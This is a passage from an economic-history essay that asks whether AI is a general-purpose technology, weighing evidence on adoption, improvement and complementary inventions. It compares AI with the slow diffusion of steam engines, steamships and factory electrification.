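The models of waiting inventors and missing components assume a technology that many industries will use. Whether AI is such a technology is a factual question, and researchers usually test the three criteria separately: wide use, continued improvement, and further inventions in the fields that use it. Most agree that AI keeps improving. They disagree more about the other two criteria, and a few doubt that the category is useful.

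### Wide use

Historians usually call a technology general-purpose only after watching it for decades, which is too late for a manager deciding what to invest in. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could machine learning be a general purpose technology?*, looked for earlier signs in online job advertisements. A firm that wants to use a new technology often has to hire people who understand it, so job advertisements give some idea of which firms are adopting it. They compared several emerging technologies this way and checked their method against older methods based on patents. They found that machine learning (software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote) and related data science were "relatively likely" to be general-purpose. This result only ranks machine learning against the other candidates, so it could rank high and still fall far short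 of electricity.

Few job advertisements mentioned AI until recently. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence’s New Clothes?*, report that in the United States in 2019 the share was 2.4% in the information sector, 0.1% in construction, and 0.5% or less in twelve of the twenty sectors. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, report 7% across all sectors in May 2026 and 31% in the information sector. The two sets of figures may count different skills, but the increase is too large for that to explain all of it.

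Job advertisements become a worse guide to AI adoption as AI becomes easier to use. An office can give its staff a chatbot without hiring a machine-learning engineer, so a method that relies on job advertisements wouldn't count that office.

Another approach is to ask how much of people's work AI could help with. *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018) scored 18,156 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, for how well they suited machine learning. Most occupations included at least some suitable tasks, but machine learning could fully automate few occupations, and benefiting from it usually meant redesigning the job.

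Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock did a similar exercise for language models in *GPTs are GPTs*. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. In the 2023 version of the paper, about 15% of American work tasks met this standard with a language model alone. With additional software built around the model, the share rose to between 47% and 56%. Most of the exposed tasks therefore depended on complementary investment in building that software.

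Exposure scores estimate where AI could spread, but not when. Baily and his co-authors cite a 2026 paper by Yin, Vu and Persico that found the scores highly sensitive to the assumptions behind them. Surveys of actual use are also inconclusive, with results ranging from 17% of American firms to 88% of a sample made up mostly of large firms.

### Continued improvement

AI passes this test most easily, although rising benchmark scores are weaker evidence than they seem. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily et al., 2025) points out that a developer can get a better model just by spending more on computers and data, whereas productivity rises only if people get more from the same inputs. The paper therefore looks for falling costs at a fixed level of performance.

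Both the software and the hardware used for AI have improved. By one estimate, better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. An Nvidia graphics chip that cost $349 in 2007 could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, while one that cost $299 in 2024 could do 15.1 trillion. The price of a given amount of computing therefore fell by about 98% in seventeen years.

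AI's improvement could slow down. Until about 2003, chipmakers shrank the length and width of a chip's features by 30% with each generation, roughly halving each feature's area. They have shrunk features far more slowly since then, and now get some of their gains from larger chips and different designs. Vannuccini and Prytkova add that AI advances in bursts, because algorithms, chips and data have to improve together.

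### Further inventions

Inventions built on AI are easy to find. Baily and his co-authors count ChatGPT as one, because it gave ordinary people access to models that users had previously reached through their own programs or a website for developers. They also list coding assistants, software that connects AI models to robots, and design tools that produce a range of products to choose from instead of just one.

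Many of these inventions come from AI companies and other technology firms. The third mark concerns inventions by users, such as hospitals and factories, and here the evidence is thinner. The 2025 paper mentions contract-review software at the bank JP Morgan Chase, which reportedly saved 360,000 hours of work by lawyers and loan officers. But that report dates from 2017, before the current language models existed. The paper's examples of reorganised firms also come from a book published in 2020. By 2026, its authors were calling it an open question whether firms would make the organisational changes that generative AI needs to be "a true GPT", meaning a general-purpose technology. (Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, code and the like.)

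Earlier machine learning gives a rough idea of the possible delay. According to the 2025 paper, Amazon was using it to forecast demand in 2009 and Google was using it in search by 2011, but it only began to catch on at other firms in 2018. Bresnahan argues that companies that had been digital from the start adopted it sooner because they could replace existing software with AI without having to invent much else.

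In the OECD's 2025 assessment, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, Calvino, Haerle and Liu reviewed theory and early evidence and added some descriptive analysis. They conclude that generative AI has "considerable potential to qualify" and appears to show all three marks. They expect any large productivity gains to come especially through the inventions AI prompts, perhaps after a delay, and to depend on government policy. Of the three marks, prompting inventions has the least direct evidence from users.

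### Light bulb, dynamo and microscope

Baily and his co-authors also ask how long AI's effect on growth could last, and use three older inventions to illustrate the possibilities. The light bulb is their example of a one-off gain. The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, is their example of a general-purpose technology. It let factories replace belts and shafts with wires and motors, and then rearrange their machines, so one gain followed another. The compound microscope is their example of an invention that makes research more productive, which economists call an "invention of a method of invention".

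An invention can belong to more than one class. Even the light bulb had some of the dynamo's effect, because demand for lighting led companies to build central power stations.

Inventions in the microscope's class need not be instruments. The 2025 paper includes the printing press, the DNA sequencer, and the corporate laboratory, which it dates to General Electric in 1900. The economist Zvi Griliches also put the hybridisation of corn in this class, because it was a way to create new varieties and not just a single better plant.

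The difference affects how quickly the gains arrive, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose output per hour normally grows by 1.5% a year. A light bulb that raises it by 5% over ten years adds about half a percentage point to growth each year for that decade and nothing after that. If growth is proportional to what researchers discover, a microscope that makes them 20% more productive raises growth to 1.8% a year permanently. The microscope's total gain passes 5% after sixteen or seventeen years, or just over three if it doubles researchers' productivity.

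So an invention that improves research can have an enormous effect in the long run but little effect at first. The example leaves out the delay between a discovery and its use. The compound microscope dates from about 1620, but the germ theory of disease didn't arrive until the nineteenth century. The example also assumes that discoveries don't get harder to make. If they do, a one-off improvement in research eventually stops raising the growth rate, although output stays higher than it would have been.

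Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern made the case for AI as a method of invention in a 2019 paper, before generative AI became widespread. They argue that much research is a laborious search in which each extra attempt is expensive. A chemist looking for a new alloy might have to make and test hundreds of mixtures. Machine learning can predict which ones are likely to have the right properties, so the chemist tests fewer. The same learning methods can help chemists, biologists and economists, whereas hybridisation only helped plant breeders.

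If AI speeds up research on AI, it could also become good enough for other work sooner. An OECD paper, *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth* (2024), singles out AI's capacity for autonomy and self-improvement for a similar reason. A steam engine could help fuel other steam engines by pumping water out of a coal mine, but it couldn't help design them.

Baily and his co-authors offer three kinds of evidence that generative AI is a general-purpose technology. The first is that American patents related to AI began rising in 2018, soon reached a level 50% higher, and have stayed there since 2019. But the patent count mostly measures research *on* AI, and the rise came several years before ChatGPT.

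The second comes from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI system. Anthropic matched millions of them to about 3,500 tasks in O*NET. Scientists make up 0.9% of American workers, but their occupations account for 6.4% of the prompts, about seven times their share of the workforce. For computing and mathematical occupations, the ratio is about eleven. However, Anthropic did not know who wrote the prompts. It split each task's prompts equally among all the occupations that include the task, so a student's statistics homework could count partly as science. Tasks that the paper identifies as scientific discovery made up only 0.9% of all prompts, and most of those involved building mathematical models or simulations.

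The third is what executives tell investors. Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI within ten words of terms such as "research" or "discover" on their earnings calls. This test is loose, because it would also count a company whose executive cites market research about AI.

None of this measures whether researchers discover more with AI than without it. Early drafts of the 2025 paper cited a study that seemed to measure this and reported that AI greatly sped up the discovery of new materials. The study author's university and prominent researchers later questioned whether the work was genuine. Baily and his co-authors stopped relying on it and wrote that credible evidence on this question would be a timely contribution.

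In 2025 they nevertheless called the case for generative AI as a general-purpose technology "compelling" and the case for it as a method of invention "strong". They admitted that wide use was the hardest of the general-purpose criteria to establish. In the abstract of the 2026 version, they claim only "suggestive evidence" for both. In the conclusion, they find strong evidence that generative AI has the *potential* to be both, which is easier to show than that it already is.

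They expect a noteworthy rise in productivity in either case, but give a wide range for its size and timing. They measure that rise against an economy without generative AI, so growth may not visibly speed up. Earlier digital technologies already contribute to the existing growth trend, and if their contribution is fading, generative AI has to make up for that loss before it can raise growth above the trend.

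### A system rather than a single technology

Vannuccini and Prytkova applied the same criteria in 2021 and concluded that AI doesn't meet them. They distinguish between having many uses and being widely used, because a technology can turn up in every industry and still do very little in most of them. In a US census survey covering 2017, only 2.8% of firms were using or testing machine learning. Prytkova found that AI had gained links to more industries than any other digital technology she studied, but those links were the weakest on average.

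They also apply a test that Clifford Bekar and his co-authors proposed in 2018, under which a general-purpose technology should have no close substitutes and the systems built on it should stop working without it. They argue that AI fails this test because firms could go back to older software or to people.

This test seems too strict for a young technology. When a technology that spreads by redomaining is new, whatever people used before is still a substitute. Mine owners could have gone back to horses in 1712, and an early electric factory could have gone back to steam. A technology becomes hard to remove only after people have rebuilt their work around it, so hardly any technology could pass until most of the lag was over.

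Some of their other evidence is now out of date. They described systems that mostly did one task each, such as recognising images, whereas a single language model can now write code, translate and summarise contracts. The shares of job advertisements they relied on have also grown many times over.

Their alternative is more convincing. They class AI as a large technical system, one that combines many parts under many owners, like a railway network or an electricity supply. AI's main parts are algorithms, computing hardware and data, and different customers want different parts improved. A maker of driverless cars wants accurate algorithms and chips that use little power, while a drug company wants algorithms it can explain and access to medical records. Historians of such systems use the term "reverse salient" for a part that has fallen behind and holds back the rest.

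Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model of makers and users suggests that much of AI's delay would come from users who are slow to invent applications, but Vannuccini and Prytkova think it comes mostly from suppliers, who have to obtain data, chips and skilled staff before they have a product to sell. General models have since weakened part of this argument, because a firm can often use one without collecting its own training data. AI still needs chips and electricity, though, so a shortage of either could delay every industry at once, even those that are ready to use AI.

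The two sides disagree less about AI's role in research. Vannuccini and Prytkova themselves say AI is nearer to a method of invention than to a general-purpose technology, although they cite work from 2020 in which AI still only assisted health scientists.

### Applying the label before the effects

Some economic historians object to the category as well as to AI's place in it. Alexander Field asked in a 2008 paper whether economic history needs general-purpose technologies at all. The question is understandable, given how varied the proposed examples are. A list that Baily and his co-authors adapt from Lipsey's work has sixteen entries, including the domestication of plants, writing, the waterwheel, the three-masted sailing ship, the factory system and lean production. It mixes objects with ways of organising work, and has separate entries for steam engines and railways, and for the internal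 combustion engine and the motor vehicle. Other scholars have nominated carbon nanotubes, 3D printing and a technique for recombining DNA.

General-purpose technologies are too varied to have a typical lag. They include both the waterwheel and the internet, so knowing that AI is one of them isn't enough to decide whether to expect a delay of ten years or two hundred. We have to estimate the lag from particular cases that resemble AI in some relevant way, and we can't identify those cases from the label alone.

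The usual examples of general-purpose technologies are the ones that succeeded. They rarely include technologies that looked general at first but found only a few uses, so comparing AI with these examples makes a large eventual effect look more certain than it is.

People apply the label early anyway. In the abstract of a 2018 talk, *What Can Machine Learning Do?*, Erik Brynjolfsson said it was "clear" that machine learning was a general-purpose technology, but noted little agreement about which tasks it did well. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, describes AI as capital, labour, infrastructure and a general-purpose technology at once, which makes it hard to see what evidence would count against any of these descriptions.

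Observers can measure a young technology's improvement directly and partly check whether it leads to new inventions, but they can only forecast wide use until it happens. Baily and his co-authors say the ultimate test is whether firms can use generative AI profitably at scale. Until then, calling AI a general-purpose technology means that it has improved quickly, has many possible uses, and will probably spread.

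Most of the argument about lags holds even if AI is not a general-purpose technology. A hospital that has to reorganise before it benefits from AI will face a delay whether or not AI ever transforms farming. But if AI doesn't qualify, people lose the main reason to expect its effects to be large, economy-wide and long-lasting, and they can't simply predict its future from the history of electricity.

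### Old needs and new ones

Most present uses of AI seem to be redomaining, in which a new technology serves an existing need. Programmers, writers, designers and teachers use AI for work they were already doing. Vannuccini and Prytkova go further and argue that firms mostly adopt AI by replacing existing software with more sophisticated software, so it takes over tasks that computers were already doing.

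A new product may serve a need that people can already meet another way. Vannuccini and Prytkova give driverless cars as an example of an activity that AI creates from scratch, but human drivers already take passengers across town. A driverless car therefore faces a high threshold, because it has to be about as safe and cheap as a human driver.

Other uses serve an old need that mostly went unmet because meeting it cost too much. Wealthy investors have long had portfolios made for them, and generative AI can lower the cost for everybody else. For a customer who would otherwise get no advice, AI doesn't have to match a good adviser to be worth using. Comparisons between AI and professionals may miss this lower threshold.

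New needs are harder to find, and AI itself created several of the clearest ones. Vannuccini and Prytkova cite evidence that companies have begun to change the wording of their financial reports because they expect algorithms to read them. People also have to check the output of AI systems and protect the systems from attacks designed to confuse them. Research may supply more examples. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan showed in 2017 that software could recover historical prejudices from collections of text too large for any group of people to read.

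The data probably understate these new needs. Exposure studies start from O*NET's list of tasks that people already do, and Anthropic sorted its conversations into the same list. A use of AI that matches no existing job has to be counted under the nearest listed task or left out.

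## Steam power, from mine pumps to ocean ships

Steam engines were good enough to drain coal mines in 1712, but steamships could not match sailing ships for bulk cargo on the longest ocean routes until about 1895. Fuel consumption explains most of the delay. The first engines burned 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour (one horsepower delivered for one hour), while the best engines of the early twentieth century burned 2 pounds or less. As fuel consumption fell, steam became worthwhile for new uses.

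### From the mine to the mill

In Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and air pressure drove the piston into the vacuum. The spray also cooled the cylinder, so the engine wasted much of its fuel reheating the metal on every stroke. According to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018), early engines burned 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour and were usable only at coal mines, where they ran on fragments too small to sell. Operators cut this to 30 pounds through small improvements. Between 1769 and 1772, the engineer John Smeaton cut it to 17.6 pounds by adjusting every part of the same basic design.

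Smeaton's 1769 survey supports the figure of 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* records that fifteen engines he surveyed at Newcastle raised an average of 5.59 million pounds of water one foot per bushel of coal. A horsepower-hour is 1.98 million foot-pounds, so if a bushel weighed 84 pounds, these engines burned about 30 pounds per horsepower-hour.

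James Watt, who patented his engine in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) puts Watt's engines at 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. The seventeen Watt engines that *The Cornish Pumping Engine* lists for Cornwall in 1793 burned less, about 8.5 pounds by calculation. Coal was very expensive in Cornwall, so its mines had more to gain from an efficient engine than mines that dug their own coal.

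Watt's engines could also turn machinery, but a mill owner with a good river already had power. Crafts gives these figures for Britain:

| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 (in 1910) |

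The first cost is for a mine pump, and the others are for a textile mill in a place with cheap coal, such as Manchester. None are adjusted for inflation. Steam power only matched water power in 1830, sixty-one years after Watt's patent, and water power had more than doubled in that time.

The cost of steam power in mills hardly changed between 1800 and 1830, although better engines already existed. Arthur Woolf and other engineers in Cornwall were using high-pressure steam, which got more work from each pound of coal. Lancashire's mill owners did not adopt it. High pressure was worthwhile in Cornwall but not in their mills, because their coal was cheap, the new engines cost more to install, and spinning needed very reliable power. That changed only after a better boiler, the Lancashire boiler, was invented in the early 1840s. Coal use then fell to about 5 pounds per horsepower-hour by the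 middle of the century and 2 pounds in the early twentieth century.

Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of Britain's steam power, and farming used hardly any. American manufacturers had plenty of rivers, and steam became cheaper than water power in most places there only in the 1850s.

Lightness mattered more than fuel economy in locomotives, because a train could take on coal along the line. Britain's first major railway, the Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, before most mills had reason to use high-pressure steam.

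### Coal and cargo space

A ship on the open sea has to carry its own fuel, and every ton of coal takes up room that could have held paying cargo. In long tons of 2,240 pounds,

cargo room = capacity − (coal per horsepower-hour × horsepower × hours at sea) / 2,240

Take a ship of 1,000 horsepower on a 20-day voyage. Its engine delivers 1,000 × 24 × 20 = 480,000 horsepower-hours. At 10 pounds each, the ship burns about 2,140 tons of coal, and at 2 pounds about 430. If it can carry 2,500 tons of coal and cargo together (an invented figure), the tons left for cargo are:

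| Coal per horsepower-hour | 5-day voyage | 10-day voyage | 20-day voyage | 40-day voyage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pounds | 1,960 | 1,430 | 360 | none |
| 5 pounds | 2,230 | 1,960 | 1,430 | 360 |
| 2 pounds | 2,390 | 2,290 | 2,070 | 1,640 |

Halving coal use from 10 pounds to 5 adds 14% to a ship's cargo space on a five-day voyage. On a 20-day voyage, it frees four times as much space. A gradual improvement in engines can therefore make almost no difference on a short route but determine whether steamships are practical on a long one.

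With 5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour and 20 days at sea, the invented ship uses 43% of its cargo space for coal, which is close to the real figure. A steamer built in 1855 needed about 40% to cross the Atlantic and would have lost money on the trip, according to Transport Geography's *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890*.

Steamers could refuel on the way, but someone had to deliver the coal first, and on long routes sailing ships did this more cheaply than steamers. *The Collier Problem* cites a claim that the British shipping line P&O needed 170 sailing ships to supply its 50 steamships.

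In 1838, when a ship first crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam power, marine engines burned about 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. Higher steam pressure halved this by the early 1850s. The next big saving came from the compound engine, in which steam pushes one piston and then a second, larger one. GG Archives' *Coal Used in Steamships* dates its introduction in ships to 1856. Sea History (1992) compares a typical simple engine, at over 4 pounds, with a compound engine, at 2 pounds or less. Crafts's average for 1870 is a little higher, at about 2.5 pounds, but falls to 1.25 by 1914.

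The economic historian C. Knick Harley worked out when steam could compete with sail for bulk cargo on different voyages, in a chapter of *Change and Adaptation in Maritime History* (Fischer and Panting, 1985):

| Approximate date | Voyage from Britain | Distance by steamer |
|---|---|---|
| 1855 | Northern Europe | 500 miles |
| 1865 | Mediterranean, for fruit and cotton | up to 3,000 miles |
| 1870 | North America, for grain | 3,000 miles |
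| 1870 | Bombay | 6,200 miles |
| 1875 | New Orleans, for cotton | 5,000 miles |
| 1880 | Calcutta | 8,200 miles |
| 1895 | American west coast, for grain and ore | 13,500 miles |

Bombay is out of sequence because of the Suez Canal, which opened at the end of 1869. The canal cut the voyage from 11,500 miles to 6,200, but sailing ships could not practically use it, so steam became competitive with sail on that route without any change in the engine. Longer steam voyages then made saving coal more valuable, and shipowners quickly adopted the compound engine, although it was still expensive. Harley thinks they would have done so by the late 1870s even without the canal. Technics History's *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) describes how the shipowner Alfred Holt built economical steamers for the eastern trade before the canal opened and then profited from the timing.

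Hull weight, as well as fuel, limited steamships. Crafts adds that cheap, high-quality steel, available by the 1880s, made hulls lighter, so ships could carry more cargo.

The threshold also depended on what a ship carried. Mail from London to Bombay took an average of 108 days on the sailing ships of 1824–1832. By 1840, railways, steamships and an overland crossing of Egypt had cut this to 39 days. Letters take up little room and people will pay extra to send them quickly, so steam was worth using for mail about thirty years before it was for Indian bulk cargo.

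Sailing ships were improving too, which raised the standard steam had to meet. Kelly, Ó Gráda and Solar find that losses on ocean routes roughly halved between the 1780s and the 1820s, and they dispute the usual view that shipping technology did not improve before the iron steamship. Harley found that the price of carrying grain from San Francisco by sail was still falling by 4.3% a year between 1873 and 1890, compared with 5.7% for steam freight from Bombay.

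### Steam in the productivity figures

Crafts estimated how much steam added each year to the growth of British output per worker. He combined the effect of workers having more steam equipment with the effect of steam power and transport becoming cheaper to supply. For example, he estimated the second effect for factory engines between 1870 and 1910 by multiplying the fall in the yearly cost of one horsepower, from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices, by the 9.66 million horsepower in use. The saving was £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP, which is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year over the forty years.

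| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | negligible | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam raised output per worker by a total of about 1% between 1760 and 1830, and by about 28% between 1830 and 1910. Its contribution peaked between 1850 and 1870, roughly 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent.

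A technology can spread quickly for decades with little visible effect on national statistics if it starts as a very small part of the economy. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 4.3% a year between 1760 and 1800, doubling about every sixteen years. This was faster than the 3.9% of 1870–1910, but income from engines was only 0.1% of national income in the earlier period, compared with 2.2% in the later one. The extra equipment therefore added about 0.004 percentage points a year to growth in the first period and 0.09 in the second.

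Freight rates support this timing for ships. Harley (1988), in *Ocean Freight Rates and Productivity, 1740–1913*, found that British rates fell only modestly before 1850 and then rapidly as metal steamships came into use. In a study discussed by Marginal Revolution (2017), Luigi Pascali attributes at least half of the trade boom of 1850–1905 to steamships, but finds that only a few countries, those with more inclusive institutions, benefited from the boom.

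Crafts did not try to count the gains that steam made possible elsewhere in the economy. Some of the largest probably came from the Corliss engine, an American design whose improved valves gave smoother power and saved fuel. A factory that runs on water has to stand beside a suitable river, while one with a good steam engine can stand in a city, close to workers, suppliers and customers. *A General-Purpose Technology at Work* (Rosenberg and Trajtenberg, 2004) used detailed records of where Corliss engines and waterwheels were in the late nineteenth-century United States. Growing cities might have bought more engines, so a simple comparison of places would not show whether the engines caused the growth. The paper therefore estimated the effect in two stages, and concluded that the engines were a catalyst for industry's massive move into large cities.

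No calculation of coal saved includes this kind of gain. It also takes longer to appear, because it needs new buildings and a new workforce in a different place. Britain's first Corliss engine dates from 1861, and Crafts thinks that counting such effects would make the late peak even clearer.

### Waiting for better engines and waiting for users

Steam stayed within the small industries that first used it mainly because it cost too much everywhere else. Crafts attributes its slow spread to the poor economics of low-pressure engines. Steam's long delay nonetheless often serves as evidence that economies are slow to reorganise. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) draws roughly this lesson from earlier technologies, and explains steam's late gains by the small size of those first industries.

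In factories, the delay between Watt's patent in 1769 and steam's peak contribution in 1850–1870 can be roughly divided in two. Making the engine good enough took a little over seventy years, or 70–90% of the delay, until high pressure began to pay in textile mills in the early 1840s. Uptake took the remaining ten to thirty years. This matches the switching model, in which most of the delay comes before switching is profitable for anyone.

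Railways and steamships also spread quickly once they were worth building. By 1855, 25 years after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened, the capital invested in British railways equaled 30% of GDP. Railways' contribution to growth was already considerable in their first twenty years and peaked in the next twenty. After the Suez Canal opened, shipowners spent five years building steamers to replace part of the sailing fleet, but sailing ships made up about a third of the tonnage arriving in Britain from Bombay and Sindh throughout the 1870s.

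Slow loading and unloading in ports caused some of the delay. Larger steamers were cheaper to run at sea, but Harley calculates that doubling a ship's size without loading and unloading it any faster would have raised the cost per ton by a quarter. Shipowners therefore had to wait for better ports. Known improvements could also take a long time to reach seagoing ships. Robert L. Stevens built an efficient type of boiler in New Jersey in 1832, but GG Archives describes its adoption at sea as very slow.

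The division is uncertain for two reasons. First, Harley dated his thresholds partly from the ships working each route. If owners were slow to switch, his dates are too late, and the lag after them looks shorter than it was. Second, engines improved partly through use. Operators improved Newcomen's design by running it, and engineers put much more effort into high pressure once mills could profit from it. Faster uptake might therefore have produced a good engine sooner.

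Steam is a weaker guide to a technology that improves within months, because steam engines improved slowly. Marine engines took about fifteen years to get from 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour to 5, almost twenty more to reach 2.5, and over forty more to halve that again. Crafts notes that steam had no equivalent of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. A shipowner could order a steamer and run it for years before a much better engine became available.

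If AI improves fast enough, it could cross as wide a range of thresholds in a few years as steam did in most of two centuries. Steam offers no example of users facing new versions faster than they could reorganise around the old ones. If this happens with AI, some users might put off reorganising because a better version is always about to appear.

The eighty-year figure is therefore a poor estimate of how long adoption will take once AI is good enough for a given job, because engineers spent most of those years making the engine good enough. The ten to thirty years of uptake are a better estimate, but they come from an economy that had to lay track, enlarge harbours and build iron ships.

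## Electric motors and business computers

Factory owners could buy a useful electric motor in the 1880s, but the big rise in American manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s. Businesses began using computers in the 1950s, and American productivity growth picked up only after 1995. When the economic historian Paul David wrote *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), economists could not understand why computers had brought so little growth. He answered that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. A year earlier, David (1989) had suggested that people in 1900 might have said dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

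The comparison between electric motors and business computers is now standard evidence that people need decades to work out what a new technology is for. In History News Network's account, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric machine and gained almost nothing until they realized they could redesign the factory. This fairly describes many factories, but it omits how poor and expensive electric power was for much of that time.

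### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

In an older factory, one large steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts along the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to rows of machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that every shaft turned all day, however few machines were in use. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

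Factory owners first used electric motors to turn the same shafts that steam engines had turned. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the new motors stood in the basement near the old steam engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but its machinery worked as before.

Group drive came next. Each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines, so a department with no work could switch its shaft off. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of a factory's production costs, so even a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

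In the last arrangement, unit drive, every machine had its own motor. It usually cost more to install than group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. The motors together often had five to seven times the capacity of the single motor that could have driven the group. Manufacturers came to want unit drive because removing the shafts let them run cranes overhead and place machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer travelled back and forth. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area.

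In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that switching to electricity often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The estimates came from people who had chosen electricity and were speaking to other engineers, so they probably overrepresent successes. But they show that the main benefit was publicly known almost twenty years before it appeared in national figures.

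Devine gives these figures for American manufacturing:

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | over 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electricity's share of factory power rose from almost nothing to more than half, and output per hour grew by about 1.2% a year. Over the next ten years, the share rose by only another 25 percentage points, but output per hour grew by 5.6% a year. Anyone tracking the share alone would have expected the gains earlier, because it didn't distinguish motors that turned old shafts from motors that each drove a single machine. Unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, became the usual form of electric drive only after the First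 World War.

### Why factories waited

Electric power had to cross several capability thresholds, starting with the motor. Before 1885, motors usually delivered less than one horsepower. Frank Sprague's 1885 motors were reliable and more powerful, but direct-current motors like his gave off sparks, a serious danger in a mill full of cotton lint. Westinghouse began selling Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor in 1892. It was cheaper and lighter and did not spark, but varying its speed hurt its performance, and many machines had to run at several speeds. This mattered less after 1900, when factories began to use more specialised machines that needed only a narrow range of speeds.

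Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, which they had always built with pulleys for a belt. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their products for unit drive, and in 1928 a textbook still described building the motor into the tool as a trend.

The price and supply of power probably held factories back the most. In 1891 electricity was usually cheaper than steam for a workshop that needed little power, but a large plant did better with its own steam engine. In 1909 factories still generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves. Utilities could offer cheaper power once they had large steam turbines and alternating current, which travels long distances economically. By 1919, 57% of factory motor capacity ran on purchased electricity.

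David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, say that electrification gained momentum only after 1914–1917, when utilities' prices fell substantially in real terms. They credit politics as well as engineering, because utilities had largely escaped regulation by individual towns, which made it easier to raise money and build regional networks.

David and Wright nevertheless attribute most of the slow adoption before the 1920s to old factories that still worked. Unlike habit, this explanation allows that an owner who fully understood electricity could still have been right to wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running a steam mill costs $90 per bale of cloth, running an electric mill costs $80, and paying for a new mill of either kind adds $15. Someone building a new mill would choose electricity, because it costs $95 per bale in total and steam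 costs $105. Someone who already owns a steam mill can keep running it for $90, so they would not switch until it wears out or the gap in running costs exceeds $15.

Some owners must also have been slow to see the possibilities. Devine thinks manufacturers had to change how they viewed electricity, from a way of bringing power to the factory to a way of organising production inside it. But the engineer H. C. Spaulding had already explained the case for group drive in 1891, and by 1904 most observers expected nearly all large tools to have their own motors. A General Electric engineer, who would have known the technology well, was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926.

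The length of the lag depends on which of these improvements counts as crossing the threshold. The productivity surge began around 1919, which was 27 years after the alternating-current motor of 1892 but only two to five years after power prices fell in 1914–1917, although the rebuilding then took up most of the 1920s. The longer lag applies better to a riverside mill that could generate its own cheap electricity, and the shorter one to a factory that had to buy its power.

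### Evidence from individual factories

David and Devine relied mainly on national and industry totals and on engineers' reports, because the census returns of individual American factories from this period no longer exist. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, instead used the reports of North Carolina's labour department, which list individual factories and their power sources. His main data cover 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. Over those years, the share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%, and the share using steam fell from 82% to 17%.

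Damron followed the same mills over time and compared those that switched to electricity with those that had not. A simple comparison of electric and steam mills could mislead, because a well-run mill might both produce more and electrify sooner. In the mills that switched, output per worker rose by about 10%, and total factor productivity, which also accounts for machinery and horsepower, rose by about 9%.

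Damron then looked for the source of the gain. Electrified mills had more spindles and more power per worker, but these differences explained little of it. The mills were not significantly more likely to run night shifts or make more valuable cloth. He concluded by elimination that they must have arranged their machines better, but he had no floor plans to check this directly.

Damron's comparison of full and partial electrification supports the same conclusion. Mills that ran only on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced only about 1% more, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This comparison does not follow the same mills over time, so the fully electric ones may have been more productive for other reasons, such as newer buildings. In other industries, where Damron could match 1,140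 factories between 1915 and 1920, electrification was associated with a rise of about 25% in output per worker.

Damron's evidence on who electrified supports the explanations based on power supply and old equipment:

- Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away. Beyond 30 kilometres the advantage disappeared.
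- Mills that ran on water switched less readily than mills that ran on steam. A water wheel costs little to run once it is there.
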